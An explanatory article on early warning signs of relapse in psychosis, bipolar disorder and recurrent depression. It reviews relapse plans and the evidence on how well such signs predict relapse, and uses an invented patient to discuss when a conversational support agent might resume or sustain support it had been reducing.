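# Early warning signs of relapse as signals for a conversational agent to resume or sustain support

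## What is a relapse signature, and what could a support agent use it for?

A relapse signature is one person's set of early warning signs, meaning the changes in sleep, mood, thinking or behaviour that came in the days or weeks before past episodes of a mental illness. The signs are usually listed in the order they tend to appear. People with bipolar disorder, psychosis or recurrent depression often write theirs down with a nurse or therapist and attach a relapse plan, a written agreement on what to do if the signs return and who does it. Clinicians have taught this method since at least the 1990s. A newer question is whether a conversational AI system that gives emotional support (an agent, whether a general assistant or a dedicated product) could use the same list. If the agent is reducing its support as the user manages more alone, the return of these signs could be a reason to stop reducing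 it.

### Three illnesses that come back

Psychosis is a collection of symptoms in which a person loses some contact with reality. In *Understanding Psychosis*, the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) describes delusions, which are false beliefs (for example, that people on television are sending them special messages), and hallucinations, which are seeing or hearing things that others do not. Psychosis can be a symptom of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or severe depression, but a person can also have it without ever receiving any of those diagnoses. Some people who get early treatment never have another episode.

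The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in *Bipolar disorder* (2025) that about 1 in 200 people have bipolar disorder. During a manic episode, a person has an extremely high or irritable mood, a lot of energy and less need for sleep, and may spend or behave recklessly. A hypomanic episode is milder and usually disrupts everyday life less. Depressive episodes bring low mood or loss of interest for most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. People with bipolar type I have had at least one manic episode; people with type II have had hypomanic and depressive episodes but never a manic one.

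A diagnosis of recurrent depression under the ICD-11, WHO's diagnostic manual, requires at least two depressive episodes separated by several months without significant mood disturbance. CISMeF's *Recurrent depressive disorder*, an entry in Rouen University Hospital's medical catalogue, reproduces the wording. The person must never have had a manic, hypomanic or mixed episode, so a single episode of mania changes both the diagnosis and the signs worth watching for.

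Relapse is the return or marked worsening of an episode after a period of recovery or stability, but researchers measure it in different ways. Eisner, Drake and Barrowclough (2013), in *Assessing early signs of relapse in psychosis*, found at least 15 definitions in the 26 papers they discussed. Most definitions use worsening symptoms, a decline in social functioning or a change in management such as admission to hospital. Admissions are easy to count, but they are a skewed measure because services are more likely to admit someone who becomes aggressive than someone just as unwell who shows it less. Some patients still have symptoms between episodes, so some researchers count the return of symptoms after a complete absence separately from the worsening of symptoms that had been stable.

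Other reviews have also found that studies define relapse inconsistently. *Impact of schizophrenia relapse definition on the comparative effectiveness* (2022) lists 12 working definitions from observational studies, the most common of which is admission to hospital for any cause. In depression, *Administrative criteria in the relapse of depressive disorder* (Bernal-Cueto, Cegla-Schvartzman and Baca-García, 2026) reviewed 51 studies. Those using the Hamilton scale, a standard rating of depressive symptoms, set the relapse threshold anywhere from 8 to 20 points, so a patient who scored 15 could count as relapsed in one study but not in another. Some depression researchers also use "relapse" only for the return of an episode that treatment had suppressed but not ended, and call a new episode after full recovery a "recurrence".

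When researchers report that a sign predicts relapse, the relapse they predicted may have been a hospital admission, which many users of a chat product will never have. This matters when applying the research to a support agent, which has only the conversation to go on and can't detect an admission unless someone mentions it.

### Making a relapse plan

In England, NICE, the national body that sets standards for care, says in *Quality statement 2* that adults with bipolar disorder should have a care plan covering their early warning symptoms, triggers and preferred response. Orygen, an Australian youth mental health organisation, gives similar guidance for young people and their families in *Preventing relapse in first episode psychosis*. The most detailed instructions are in *The early warning symptom intervention for patients with bipolar affective disorder* (2004), which describes a procedure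 that takes three one-hour sessions, or longer if the patient needs more explanation. According to *Training to recognise the early signs of recurrence in schizophrenia*, a review of trials by Cochrane, an international network of health researchers, successful training takes around 12 sessions with highly competent therapists.

The patient and clinician identify the relapse signature while the patient is well. The patient recalls two manic episodes in detail, usually the most recent and either the first or the worst, because people remember those best. For each episode, they note when the patient lost insight, meaning the patient could no longer recognise the illness or accept treatment. A sign is usable only if it appeared early in both episodes and before the loss of insight, because the patient has to carry out the plan and won't do so after that point.

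The patient then goes through a checklist of common signs and adds personal ones, which can be odd. For example, colours may look vivid, or a modest person may start to boast or play one piece of lively music so often that the family remarks on it. The list can also include situations, such as air travel or the end of the tax year.

Next the pair have to separate these signs from ordinary bad days. The patient keeps a mood diary for at least a week, or for one menstrual cycle. They remove any manic sign that also appears in the diary, since it evidently happens without mania following. Early signs of depression are harder to separate because they are often stronger versions of what the patient feels much of the time. The pair can keep a depressive sign if it is mild or rare in the diary and builds up before a relapse, but they have to remove it if it is already severe or frequent, or goes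 up and down.

To put the remaining signs in order, the patient writes each one on a card, adds a card marked "insight", shuffles the cards and lays them out from the first change to the loss of insight. The patient then repeats the exercise for another episode, and the two orders should largely match. A relative's account or the medical notes can help if the patient can't remember.

The result is a signature of four to six signs for mania and a similar one for depression. Two or three of the earliest signs mark a warning level, at which the patient checks the list daily instead of weekly and starts using coping strategies. The later signs mark a danger level, at which the patient contacts a professional. No sign is specific enough to use alone, so the patient watches for several together.

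In the plan, the patient also names three professionals or services, at least one of them open at all hours, and lists the coping strategies that helped before and those that made things worse. Patient and clinician sign the plan, and all three contacts get a copy, though they may act differently if they think it would be better for the patient. The patient and clinician can then rehearse what to do if the signs appear on a Friday night, or if the patient's first reaction is denial or panic. They review the plan every year and after each relapse. A scare that doesn't lead to relapse is also useful, because they can look back at which signs appeared and when. Unfortunately, each relapse supplies the best new information, so a signature tends to become clearer as the patient falls ill again.

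### An invented plan

Ruth, a fictional 41-year-old schoolteacher with bipolar I disorder, has had two manic episodes and several depressions. She and a community nurse list the changes that came before them. Before both manias, she slept very little but felt fine, saw colours as brighter and messaged old colleagues after midnight. Later she took on new projects, spent money on them and talked over everyone at dinner. She also remembers being irritable, but her diary for an ordinary month records irritability on nine days, nearly all of them days when she had marking to do, so they take it off the list. They take tiredness off the depressive list because she is tired most of the time. They keep missing choir practice on that list because she missed only one practice in the diary month but stopped going altogether before her depressions.

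| | Warning level | Danger level |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of mania | Under five hours' sleep two nights running without tiredness; brighter colours; messages to old colleagues after midnight | Two or more new projects in a week; over £200 of unplanned spending; her sister tells her she is talking over people |
| What Ruth does | Checks the list daily; drops evening commitments; leaves her phone in the kitchen at night; tells her sister | Rings the nurse and asks for an appointment within the week; takes time off work; gives her sister her bank card |
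| Signs of depression | Misses choir two weeks running; leaves friends' messages unanswered for three days | Wakes at four most mornings; feels certain that she is harming her pupils |
| What Ruth does | Checks the list daily; keeps a standing Saturday walk with a friend | Rings the nurse; does not stop or change her medication on her own |

Two signs at the same level are enough to trigger it. Ruth's three contacts are the nurse, her family doctor and a 24-hour crisis team. Thoughts of suicide are on neither list because she rings the crisis team at once if she has them, whatever else is happening.

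Suppose that Ruth also talks to an agent most evenings and has given it the plan. The agent could observe some signs directly, such as what time she writes and what projects she describes. It would learn about her sleep or her sister's remark only if Ruth mentioned them. It could go through the list with her once a week, and daily once she reached the warning level. At the danger level it could do much less, because it can't examine her or change a prescription. Its job then would be to get her to ring the nurse while she still sees a reason to. Ruth could also decide, while she is well, what the agent may do once she no longer believes that she is ill.

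*The early warning symptom intervention for patients with bipolar affective disorder* is written for clinics whose staff can see a patient quickly, ideally within a week. Its method for listing a patient's early warning symptoms carries over to an agent fairly well, but its response to those symptoms carries over only if a nurse, or someone in a similar role, is available by phone.

### Fading, and the alternatives to it

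Fading is the planned, gradual reduction of support as the user manages more alone. An agent might check in weekly instead of daily, ask what the user has already tried before offering comfort, or suggest a friend who could help. This suits someone getting over a break-up or settling into a new job, because the difficulty passes, the person keeps the skills, and each week without trouble is some evidence that they need less support.

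Quiet weeks are weaker evidence that fading has worked when an illness comes in episodes. Ruth might be well for two years and then manic within a month, and an agent could not tell the two good years from successful fading. Doctors treat good periods with similar caution. WHO advises that adults with bipolar disorder who have no symptoms usually need to stay on medication for at least six months, and that people with multiple episodes usually need it for longer. Emsley, Chiliza and colleagues (2013), in *The nature of relapse in schizophrenia*, found very high relapse rates among people who stopped antipsychotic drugs, even after a single episode of psychosis. Nobody should apply these relapse rates to losing a regular conversation, which is a different kind of loss from stopping a drug. But in both cases, the fact that someone is well with support does not establish that they would be well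 without it.

This evidence does not justify permanent support for everyone with a diagnosis. NIMH notes that some people never have a second psychotic episode. Constant watching can also be a burden. Some of the bipolar patients who learned the 2004 method reported that it took a lot of energy or made them feel different from other people.

An agent that has begun to fade its support can keep fading, resume, or sustain. Resuming means restoring the withdrawn support once early warning signs appear, while sustaining means holding support steady without waiting for signs. Depression treatment offers a rough parallel. In *Empirical evidence for definitions of episode, remission, recovery, relapse and recurrence*, a return of symptoms is a reason to intensify treatment, while recovery lets the clinician either stop treatment or continue it to prevent the next episode. According to the review,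 these labels can guide treatment only if they predict the later course of the illness. Likewise, an agent that waits for warning signs before resuming support depends on those signs predicting the later course of the illness.

An agent that resumes support after an alert can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm when no relapse is coming. For example, in the week of the school play, Ruth sleeps badly and messages old colleagues late at night about costumes, so the agent returns to daily check-ins and brings up the nurse. The agent can also miss a relapse. If Ruth stops mentioning her nights, it gets no alert and keeps reducing its support while she relapses. An agent that sustains support doesn't depend on alerts, but it will give some people support they didn't need.

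Researchers use several measures of how often each error happens. Sensitivity is the share of relapses that were preceded by an alert, so high sensitivity means few missed relapses. Specificity is the share of cases without relapse that had no alert. Both are needed to judge an agent, because it could achieve perfect sensitivity by raising an alert every day or perfect specificity by never raising one.

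When Ruth looks at an alert, she wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are followed by a relapse. It depends on the agent's sensitivity and specificity and on the base rate, which is how often relapse occurs in a given group over a given time. Where relapse is rare, an alert about almost anyone in the group would be false, so most alerts can be wrong even if the agent has good sensitivity and specificity. In a group where relapse is common, a larger share of the same agent's alerts will be right. The base rate also depends on how relapse is defined. If fewer people go into hospital than score badly on a questionnaire, a researcher who counts only admissions will find more false alarms from the same agent than one who counts the scores.

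## What changes before a relapse?

Most lists of early warning signs began with someone asking patients, after an episode, what had changed before it. Ruth and her nurse made her list this way, as did the researchers who made the first general lists. But people remember a sleepless week that ended in hospital better than one that ended in nothing, and an interviewer who asks only about the weeks before an episode won't hear about the others. The alternative is to follow people while they are well, ask them the same questions every week or two, and wait for some of them to relapse. This is slow, and in a small study very few people may relapse before it ends. Much of the detail about what people notice, and how early they notice it, therefore still depends on recall.

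### Psychosis

Herz and Melville (1980), in *Relapse in schizophrenia*, held structured interviews with 145 people with chronic schizophrenia and 80 family members about the period before relapse. Most recalled a time when the patient slept badly, had trouble concentrating, lost their appetite or felt depressed. Stress at work could also cause any of these changes. Birchwood, Spencer and McGovern (2000), in *Schizophrenia*, report that signs more like psychosis, such as a feeling that people are laughing at you, are less common. These signs also tend to come later. The usual order is a vague change, then growing emotional disturbance, then open psychotic symptoms. The earliest signs therefore leave the most time to act but are the least informative about whether a relapse is coming.

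Estimates of the lead time vary widely. In Herz and Melville's interviews, as Emsley and colleagues report them, about half of the patients and 68% of the family members remembered at least a week between the first noticeable symptoms and the relapse. Others remembered one to three days, and 7–8% of patients and 11% of families remembered less than one day. Emsley and colleagues also cite *Predicting relapse in schizophrenia* (Birchwood, Smith and colleagues, 1989), in which three-quarters of relatives had noticed changes two to four weeks ahead. Eisner and colleagues, whose 2013 review covers both studies, put the usual lead time at two to three weeks. Relatives may notice changes earlier than patients do, but Herz and Melville's percentages for the two groups aren't directly comparable, because 80 family members can't have covered all 145 patients.

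All of these figures rely on people's memories. *Recognizing and Preventing Relapse in Patients With Schizophrenia* offers a partial check because it reports interviews with patients whose episode had just happened, patients whose episode was more than six months old, and relatives. It interprets the results as confirming that a warning period exists. This slightly eases the worry that people invent one as time passes, but everyone interviewed already knew that an episode had occurred.

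Some relapses come with almost no warning. In two of their own studies, Emsley and colleagues traced each patient's research visits back from the relapse and found no gradual worsening. Patients were still in remission at the last visit before it. In one of these studies, where patients had stopped taking antipsychotic drugs, caregivers recalled an average of 16 days between the first recognisable symptoms and the return of psychosis, but several patients had relapsed within days. Emsley and colleagues acknowledge that more frequent visits and more sensitive questions might have detected changes earlier. Eisner and colleagues estimate that monthly checks would catch between a quarter and a half of these early changes too late, so an agent that talks to someone most evenings would have an advantage over a clinic that checks once a month. But even an agent could miss a relapse that develops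 within a few days, especially if the person doesn't write during that time.

Birchwood, Smith and colleagues designed a questionnaire, the Early Signs Scale, to catch the changes as they happen. The patient fills in one form about what they feel, and a relative or other observer fills in another about what the patient does. The scale covers general changes as well as faint psychotic ones. Clinicians do better if they compare a patient's score with that patient's usual score, since some people are anxious or sleep badly all the time. The signs vary widely. In 2000, Birchwood and colleagues described 55 cards that help patients build a relapse signature. Some describe racing thoughts, sharper senses, more nightmares or difficulty making decisions, while others describe personal messages from the television or a belief that other people can read your mind.

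Prospective studies support part of this picture. Gleeson, McGuckian and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review of early warning signs of relapse and behavioural antecedents*, reviewed 72 studies with 6,903 participants and found that sleep, mood and suspiciousness predicted a worsening of psychotic symptoms. Some of the studies had people report how they were during the day, which relies less on memory. However, such studies mostly detect worsening over hours or a day, and it typically falls short of a relapse. Wang, Gopal and colleagues (2018), in *Trajectories and changes in individual items of positive and negative syndrome scale*, point out that prospective studies have not consistently confirmed the signs in earlier reports. It therefore seems reasonable to watch sleep, mood and suspiciousness in someone who has had psychosis, but the two-to-four-week window is much less certain.

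### Basic symptoms

Some people notice odder changes before a relapse. For example, a clock looks bent, birdsong seems to go straight into their head, or they can't choose a sandwich. Psychiatrists use the term "basic symptoms" for these subtle changes in how people experience themselves and the world, which are too mild to count as psychosis. German psychiatrists began describing them in the 1950s. Basic symptoms barely overlap with the conventional lists of warning signs.

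People with basic symptoms tend to suspect that something is wrong with them, such as a problem with their eyes, unlike people with a delusion, who are convinced that, for example, the neighbours are plotting. Eisner and colleagues note that this claim is largely anecdotal. If it is generally true, basic symptoms would suit a relapse plan well, because the person still knows that something is wrong and may be willing to mention it.

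The clock, birdsong and sandwich examples come from Eisner, Drake and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing early signs and basic symptoms as methods for predicting psychotic relapse*. They interviewed 23 people in the UK who had needed a crisis team or a hospital bed for psychosis in the previous six months. All 23 remembered conventional signs from the three months before the relapse, and 17 remembered at least one basic symptom. Only 35% mentioned a basic symptom in answer to open questions, but 70% did when the interviewer went through a checklist. The researchers also read the case notes of 21 participants. Sixteen of them had reported basic symptoms in the study, but clinicians had recorded any for only one of those 16.

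A user asked "How was your week?" probably won't mention seeing a bent clock, so the agent would have to ask about it. But a checklist can lead people to say yes to signs they haven't had. Everyone in the study had also relapsed, so the interviews can't show how many people see a bent clock and stay well.

Eisner, Bucci and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility of using a smartphone app to assess early signs, basic symptoms*, moved from recall to weekly reports. Eighteen people who had recently had an episode of psychosis used a phone app called ExPRESS once a week for up to six months. Each person answered questions about their own relapse signature, which combined conventional signs with basic symptoms that they remembered from before an earlier episode. They also reported any psychotic symptoms from that week.

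Participants completed 65% of the reports on average, but half completed at least 90% and four completed less than 13%. People who were more depressed or more afraid of relapse at the start completed fewer, and participants answered less often as the months went by. They also had regular calls from a researcher and small payments, so an agent working alone might get fewer answers. The participants were also people willing to take part. Clinical staff had thought 193 people potentially suitable, and 22 of them came to the first interview.

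Early signs and basic symptoms rose and fell with most psychotic symptoms in the same week. Early signs also predicted suspiciousness one week later, neither kind of sign significantly predicted anything two weeks later, and both predicted overall psychotic symptoms three weeks later. Three weeks of warning would fit what patients recall, but it is odd for a real warning to disappear at two weeks and return at three. Only five of the 30 comparisons across these later weeks were statistically significant, and with that many tests on 18 people, some of those results could easily be chance. Only two participants relapsed by the study's main definition, so ExPRESS is better evidence that some people will keep reporting weekly than that their reports predict relapse.

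### Mania

In bipolar disorder, mania is easier to anticipate than depression. According to *The early warning symptom intervention for patients with bipolar affective disorder*, its early signs usually differ in kind from what the person feels between episodes. The person may become overactive and more outgoing, or notice a specific change such as Ruth's brighter colours. Patients usually have two to four weeks between first noticing the signs and losing insight, though some have only a few days. Carers take about a week longer to notice, partly because they can't see what the patient is experiencing. If Ruth's sister had to rely on what she could observe, she might have one to three weeks before Ruth lost insight.

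These figures are similar to those for psychosis, but they measure a different period. The two to four weeks end when the patient stops recognising the illness, while the estimates for psychosis end at the relapse.

Less need for sleep deserves particular attention. Many people sleep badly, but those who lie awake worrying are usually tired the next day. Someone heading into mania may sleep for four hours and feel excellent. An agent that hears about a short night should therefore ask how the person felt in the morning. Hours of sleep are also easy to count, whereas patients can mistake an elated mood for being well. For this reason, the 2004 method has such patients spell out different degrees of overactivity and sociability in their mood diary. A person who feels wonderful after four hours' sleep may never mention it to a support agent, because they have no complaint.

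The evidence on mania comes from prospective research as well as recall. In *Prodromes, coping strategies and course of illness in bipolar affective disorder*, Lam, Wong and Sham (2001) interviewed 40 bipolar patients twice, 18 months apart, about the signs that came before their episodes, and concluded that patients can report these signs reliably. This supports giving an agent a written signature, since the list should still be roughly right a year later. It doesn't establish that the signs came in the order or at the time reported, because patients can give the same wrong account twice.

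### Depression

Depression tends to begin as a worsening of what the person already experiences, which is why Ruth and her nurse took tiredness off her list. In bipolar disorder, the early signs of depression vary more in timing than those of mania, but they tend to appear in the same order from one depression to the next.

People with recurrent depression who have never been manic can face a similar problem, because an episode often leaves residual symptoms, which persist after the person has largely recovered. Suppose a man still wakes early twice a week and tires easily a year after his last depression. Neither symptom is a warning for him, but waking early five days a week might be. An agent that didn't know his baseline would either keep treating his usual symptoms as warnings or learn to ignore his sleep.

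There is much less evidence about which signs are typical. Eisner and colleagues describe one small study from 2002, in which Bechdolf and others asked 24 people in remission from depression and 27 in remission from psychosis what had come before their latest episode. The depression group more often remembered losing energy and drive, wanting less contact with other people, responding to them less warmly and thinking about themselves more. They also more often recalled trouble concentrating and holding things in mind. The psychosis group more often remembered feeling overwhelmed by what was going on around them, or hearing sounds differently. These findings all rely on memory, and Bechdolf's team recruited everyone through one university hospital. A person would probably notice most of the depression group's changes in themselves before anyone else could see them, but a friend might well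 spot the withdrawal.

Thinking more about oneself can turn into rumination, or going over the same negative thoughts again and again. An agent might see this clearly in a conversation, but might also encourage it by going over the thoughts too. The 2004 method includes a warning to clinicians not to leave patients to brood before an episode, since brooding can deepen an early depression or turn early mania into a mixed state, with symptoms of both. Monitoring symptoms can also lead some patients to dwell on how depressed they are. The advice for them is to stop monitoring or to learn techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy for managing those symptoms.

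Mindfulness-based cognitive therapy, a group course that teaches meditation to people who have recovered from depression, tries to deal with this. Participants practise noticing a thought such as "I ruin everything" as a thought, without arguing with it or following where it leads. Towards the end of the course, they write down their own relapse signature and what they will do when they recognise it. An agent could help someone keep such a list, but it would need to check the list briefly and move on, because spending an hour each night discussing whether a low mood is the start of a relapse would be close to rumination.

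### Which signs could reach an agent?

The table sorts the signs of all three illnesses by how they could reach a text-based agent. The sorting is a judgement about what is possible in principle and does not show whether a language model would recognise the signs.

| | Could show in the messages themselves | Would appear only if the person reported it | May need someone else to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
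| Psychosis | Suspicion of friends or family; preoccupation with one or two subjects; jumbled thoughts | Poor sleep or appetite; sounds or objects that seem changed; nightmares | Less facial expression and fewer gestures |
| Mania | Messages late at night; boasting; a run of new projects | Less need for sleep; brighter colours; spending | The same lively music over and over; talking over people |
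| Depression | Rumination; self-criticism; fewer or shorter messages | Lost energy; poor concentration; cancelled plans | Less warmth towards family and friends |

A drop in messages is especially hard to interpret when an agent is gradually reducing its support, because people write less both when they are withdrawing from everyone and when they no longer need the help. The agent would have to ask how the person is spending their time. If they are seeing friends, the drop is probably a good sign.

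### Why the signs are hard to read

Many of these changes also happen for ordinary reasons. In the bipolar method, a patient can seek help for symptoms that turn out to be drug side effects, remnants of the last episode, another disorder or normal ups and downs. Even basic symptoms, strange as they sound, can occur without a relapse. Fourteen of the 23 people in the 2018 interviews had also experienced some at times unrelated to relapse. In a telephone survey that the 2013 review cites, 21% of 758 people from the general population reported at least one. A single basic symptom is therefore a reason to ask more questions.

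Birchwood and colleagues suggest that some early warning signs come from the illness and others from the person's attempt to make sense of it. For example, someone might sleep badly after an argument, remember that their last episode began with bad sleep, and become so frightened that they lie awake the next night too. Birchwood and colleagues think that this kind of fear, or a flat denial that anything is wrong, could make relapse more likely. If they are right, an agent that announces a possible relapse too dramatically could help bring one on. This is still a hypothesis, but it is a good reason for the agent to ask about the argument before it mentions relapse.

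General lists are a poor guide to any one person. The 23 interviewees described 79 different experiences before relapse, most of them reported by only one or two people. *The early warning symptom intervention for patients with bipolar affective disorder* reports that a person's signs, their order and their timing are usually consistent from one manic episode to the next, and cites both recall and prospective research. The evidence for such consistency is weaker for psychosis, and Birchwood and colleagues treat a new relapse signature as only a hypothesis. Someone who has had only one episode can't yet know which of the changes before it will come back. An agent should rely less on that person's list than on Ruth's, which draws on two manias and several depressions.

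Insight may also fade just as the signs become clearer. *Prodromes, precipitants, and risk factors for relapse in bipolar disorder*, a qualitative review, concludes that most patients can recognise their signs but that this depends largely on insight. For schizophrenia, Birchwood and colleagues cite a 1985 study in which 63% of patients knew that their mental state was getting worse right up to the day they relapsed, while more than a third did not.

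One of their cases shows that it can matter a lot who raises the alarm. PF, a 45-year-old mother of three, had made a relapse plan with her clinicians. About two months later, she went two nights without sleep and became extremely anxious and convinced that people meant her harm. She tried some of her coping strategies, but it was her partner who rang the keyworker. Afterwards she revised the plan and agreed to contact the keyworker sooner. Some months later, after she had a fight with her partner and reduced her medication on her own, she slept badly again and half believed that she might be the devil. This time she rang for help herself, while she could still doubt the belief. Her clinicians chose this case to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often things go this well.

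The observer form of the Early Signs Scale exists partly for patients who would not have made that call. In their 1989 study, Birchwood and colleagues found that observers' reports made up for lost insight in some patients. An agent that relies only on Ruth's answers has no such backup. Her answer "no, nothing on the list" is useful when she is well, but once she has lost insight she may sincerely say the same thing when it is wrong. The agent would then need to hear from her sister, and Ruth would have to agree to that in advance.

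## How accurately do early warning signs predict relapse?

Prospective studies give a rough estimate of how accurately early warning signs predict relapse. Most of these studies concern psychosis, where alerts have come before roughly six or seven relapses in ten. But between a fifth and just over a third of the people who did not relapse also had alerts, so where relapse is rare, most alerts will be false alarms.

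### Two reviews of psychosis

Eisner and colleagues found 11 prospective studies that reported sensitivity and specificity or gave enough data to calculate them. The median sensitivity was 61% (range 10% to 80%) and the median specificity was 81% (range 38% to 100%). Small numbers of relapses explain some of this wide variation. The 1989 study that introduced the Early Signs Scale included only eight relapses, so detecting one more or one fewer would have changed its sensitivity by over 12 percentage points. Another study's sensitivity of 75% came from detecting three of four relapses. Only two of the studies formally tested whether the signs predicted relapse better than chance.

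A decade later, Gleeson and colleagues left out studies that checked people less than once a fortnight and statistically pooled seven results, some of them from the same study. The pooled sensitivity was 71% and the specificity was 64%. The 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from 47% to 78%, so the share of people without a relapse who still have an alert could plausibly be anything from about a fifth to a half.

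Sensitivity is higher in the newer review (71%, up from 61%), but specificity is 17 points lower, so the rise does not show that prediction has improved. The two measures can be combined by comparing how common alerts are before a relapse and otherwise. In the pooled figures, 71% of relapses and 36% of other cases have an alert, so alerts are about twice as common before a relapse. The older medians give a ratio of about three, but this is a rough estimate because the two medians may not come from the same study.

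Gleeson and colleagues also report an overall accuracy score of 0.72, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against false alarms at every threshold. Roughly, given one person who relapsed and one who didn't, the signs would rank the person who relapsed as more at risk 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The choice of questionnaire also seems to matter. The Early Signs Scale predicted relapse in five studies, while a similar list, the Early Signs Questionnaire, did not predict it in three.

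Nearly all the people in these studies were psychiatric patients answering fixed questions on a schedule. An agent that asked the same questions as often might predict relapse about as well. An agent that relied on ordinary conversation would have patchier information, and whether a language model can recognise warning signs in conversation is a separate question.

### What moves the figures

Eisner and colleagues found that the studies with the longest gaps between checks tended to have lower sensitivity, but there are exceptions. Marder and colleagues (1994) checked patients every week, yet their signs preceded only 37% of relapses. Gleeson, Rawlings, Jackson and McGorry (2005) checked once a month, and their signs preceded 80%. Checking often evidently doesn't help much if patients are asked the wrong questions.

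Lists of warning signs that leave out faint psychotic symptoms have usually predicted relapse less accurately. In a study of 22 people by Tarrier and colleagues (1991), a rise in depression alone had a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 81%. Counting hallucinations too raised these figures to 63% and 88%. The lowest sensitivity in the review, 10%, came from a German study that used six everyday symptoms such as tension and trouble sleeping.

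A later study by Gaebel and Riesbeck (2014), which Gleeson and colleagues include, complicates this. It followed 135 people after a first episode of psychosis and scored two groups of symptoms separately. The general symptoms, added together, preceded 95% of relapses but had a specificity of only 40%. The more specific symptoms preceded 49% and had a specificity of 80%. So a long enough list of general symptoms can detect nearly every relapse, but it will also flag many bad weeks that don't lead to one.

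Psychotic symptoms also call for caution as warning signs because a person who has begun to hear a faint voice may already be relapsing. In the study by Subotnik and Nuechterlein (1988), the best predictor was a rise in disturbed thinking on a psychiatric rating scale, and relapse was defined as a severe score for such symptoms on the same scale. The predictor may therefore have been an early stage of the relapse itself. Such a sign may still be useful, but it leaves less time to act, and sensitivity doesn't measure how much time was left.

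The same study gives some support to judging people against their personal baseline. When the researchers compared patients who were about to relapse with other patients, the signs identified 59% of the relapses. When they compared each patient's symptoms before a relapse with that patient's own symptoms at a time when no relapse followed, the signs identified 71%, and specificity stayed at 88%. The study had 17 relapses, so the difference is two people. The researchers also chose the symptoms after seeing the data, and they used slightly different symptoms in the two comparisons.

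Accuracy also depends on the threshold, the score at which a questionnaire result triggers an alert. In their 2005 study of 35 people, Gleeson, Rawlings, Jackson and McGorry chose a threshold of 30 points on the Early Signs Scale in advance, which gave a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 47%. After the study they tried 50 points, and specificity rose to 73% while sensitivity stayed at 80%. A higher threshold normally misses more relapses, so the unchanged sensitivity is probably partly due to luck in a small sample. Researchers who choose a threshold after seeing who relapsed also tend to choose one that fits those particular people. When Eisner and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had repeated the result in a new group.

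A much larger study, Gaebel and Riesbeck (2007), shows the usual trade-off between catching relapses and avoiding false alarms. It analysed data from 339 people, 227 of whom relapsed. Each symptom on its own preceded fewer than 40% of the relapses, with specificity ranging from 69% to 95%. A combined score for all the symptoms preceded 72% of relapses, but its specificity was only 38%. Ruth's rule that two signs make an alert involves the same trade-off. If she and her nurse raised the threshold to three, she would have fewer false alarms but be more likely to miss a relapse, so they would have to decide which she minds more.

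The definition of relapse also affects how many alerts count as false. Siafis, Brandt and colleagues (2024), in *Relapse in clinically stable adult patients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder*, compared definitions using data on 2,354 people from seven trials. They recommend counting a rise of 12 points on a standard symptom scale as a relapse. About 82% of people admitted to hospital had such a rise, but so did about 31% of those who were not admitted. These percentages measure agreement between two definitions of relapse, not how accurately relapse can be predicted.

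### When treatment hides a correct alert

Clinicians who see warning signs usually act on them. If they prevent the relapse, the alert looks like a false positive. Eisner and colleagues call these cases "false false positives". In three of the 11 studies they reviewed, some or all patients received extra medication when signs appeared.

Treating people after an alert can make early warning signs look less accurate than they are. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, suppose 20 would relapse without intervention. Alerts come before 14 of those relapses, and 20 of the other 80 people have a false alarm. Sensitivity is 70%, specificity is 75%, and 14 of the 34 alerts, or 41%, are right. If clinicians treat everyone who has an alert and prevent half of the 14 relapses, a researcher would count 13 relapses, only seven of them with an alert. Apparent sensitivity would fall to 54% and specificity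 to 69%, and only 21% of alerts would seem to be right.

Treatment probably makes some correct alerts look false by preventing the symptoms they predicted. In a trial by Marder and colleagues, patients who showed warning signs received either an antipsychotic drug, fluphenazine, or a placebo. According to Gleeson and colleagues, psychotic symptoms then worsened after 48% of alerts in the placebo group and 37% in the drug group. The groups had only 19 and 17 men, so this difference could easily be due to chance. But the share of correct alerts rose over time with placebo and fell with the drug, and that difference in trend was statistically significant. Treatment can't account for all the false alerts, since about half the alerts were wrong even in the placebo group.

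An agent in use would have the same problem. If it restored support after every alert and this helped, fewer relapses would follow its alerts, and the alerts would look less accurate than they were. If the support did nothing, a developer could still count every false alarm as a prevented relapse. To distinguish these cases, the developer would need to compare the agent's records with those of similar people whose alerts did not lead to extra support. The placebo group provided this comparison in Marder's trial.

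### Daily ratings in depression

For depression, the most detailed evidence comes from people who rated their feelings several times a day while they came off antidepressants. Researchers chose this group because many were likely to relapse within a few months. In *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence* (Smit and Snippe, 2023), 41 people in remission rated the statement "I feel restless" on their phones five times a day for four months. They also filled in a weekly depression questionnaire.

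Smit and Snippe looked for change with a control chart, a tool that factories use to notice when a machine is drifting out of adjustment. The chart needs a baseline, so they used each person's first 28 days to work out their average restlessness and how much it normally varied. After that they kept a running average for each person:

new running average = 0.9 × previous running average + 0.1 × today's restlessness

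An alert occurs when the running average crosses an upper limit. At Smit and Snippe's settings, the limit settles at about 0.6 standard deviations above the baseline average. A standard deviation measures how much the person's ratings usually vary. Today's rating counts for only a tenth of the running average, so one awful day won't set off an alert by itself. If someone's restlessness jumped by one standard deviation and stayed there, the running average would take about nine days to cross the limit.

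Twenty-two of the 41 people relapsed. Fifteen of them had an alert, as did five of the 19 who stayed well, so sensitivity was 68% and specificity was 74%. Fourteen of the 15 alerts came before the first day on which the relapse could have begun. Ten came at least a month before that day, which is longer than the two or three weeks of warning that people usually recall for psychosis, but those ten covered fewer than half of the relapses.

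People with an alert had a 75% chance of relapse, but this was partly because relapse was common in the group as a whole (54%). People without an alert still had a 33% chance, so the lack of an alert did not reliably rule out relapse.

False alarms were also about as frequent as expected from the chart's design. Smit and Snippe set the limit so that a person whose restlessness had not changed would have a false alarm about once every 318 days. At that rate, roughly a quarter of people who stay well should have one within three months, and five of 19 did. An agent that ran the same chart for a year would raise at least one false alarm for about two-thirds of such people. A higher limit would produce fewer false alarms, but real changes would take longer to detect.

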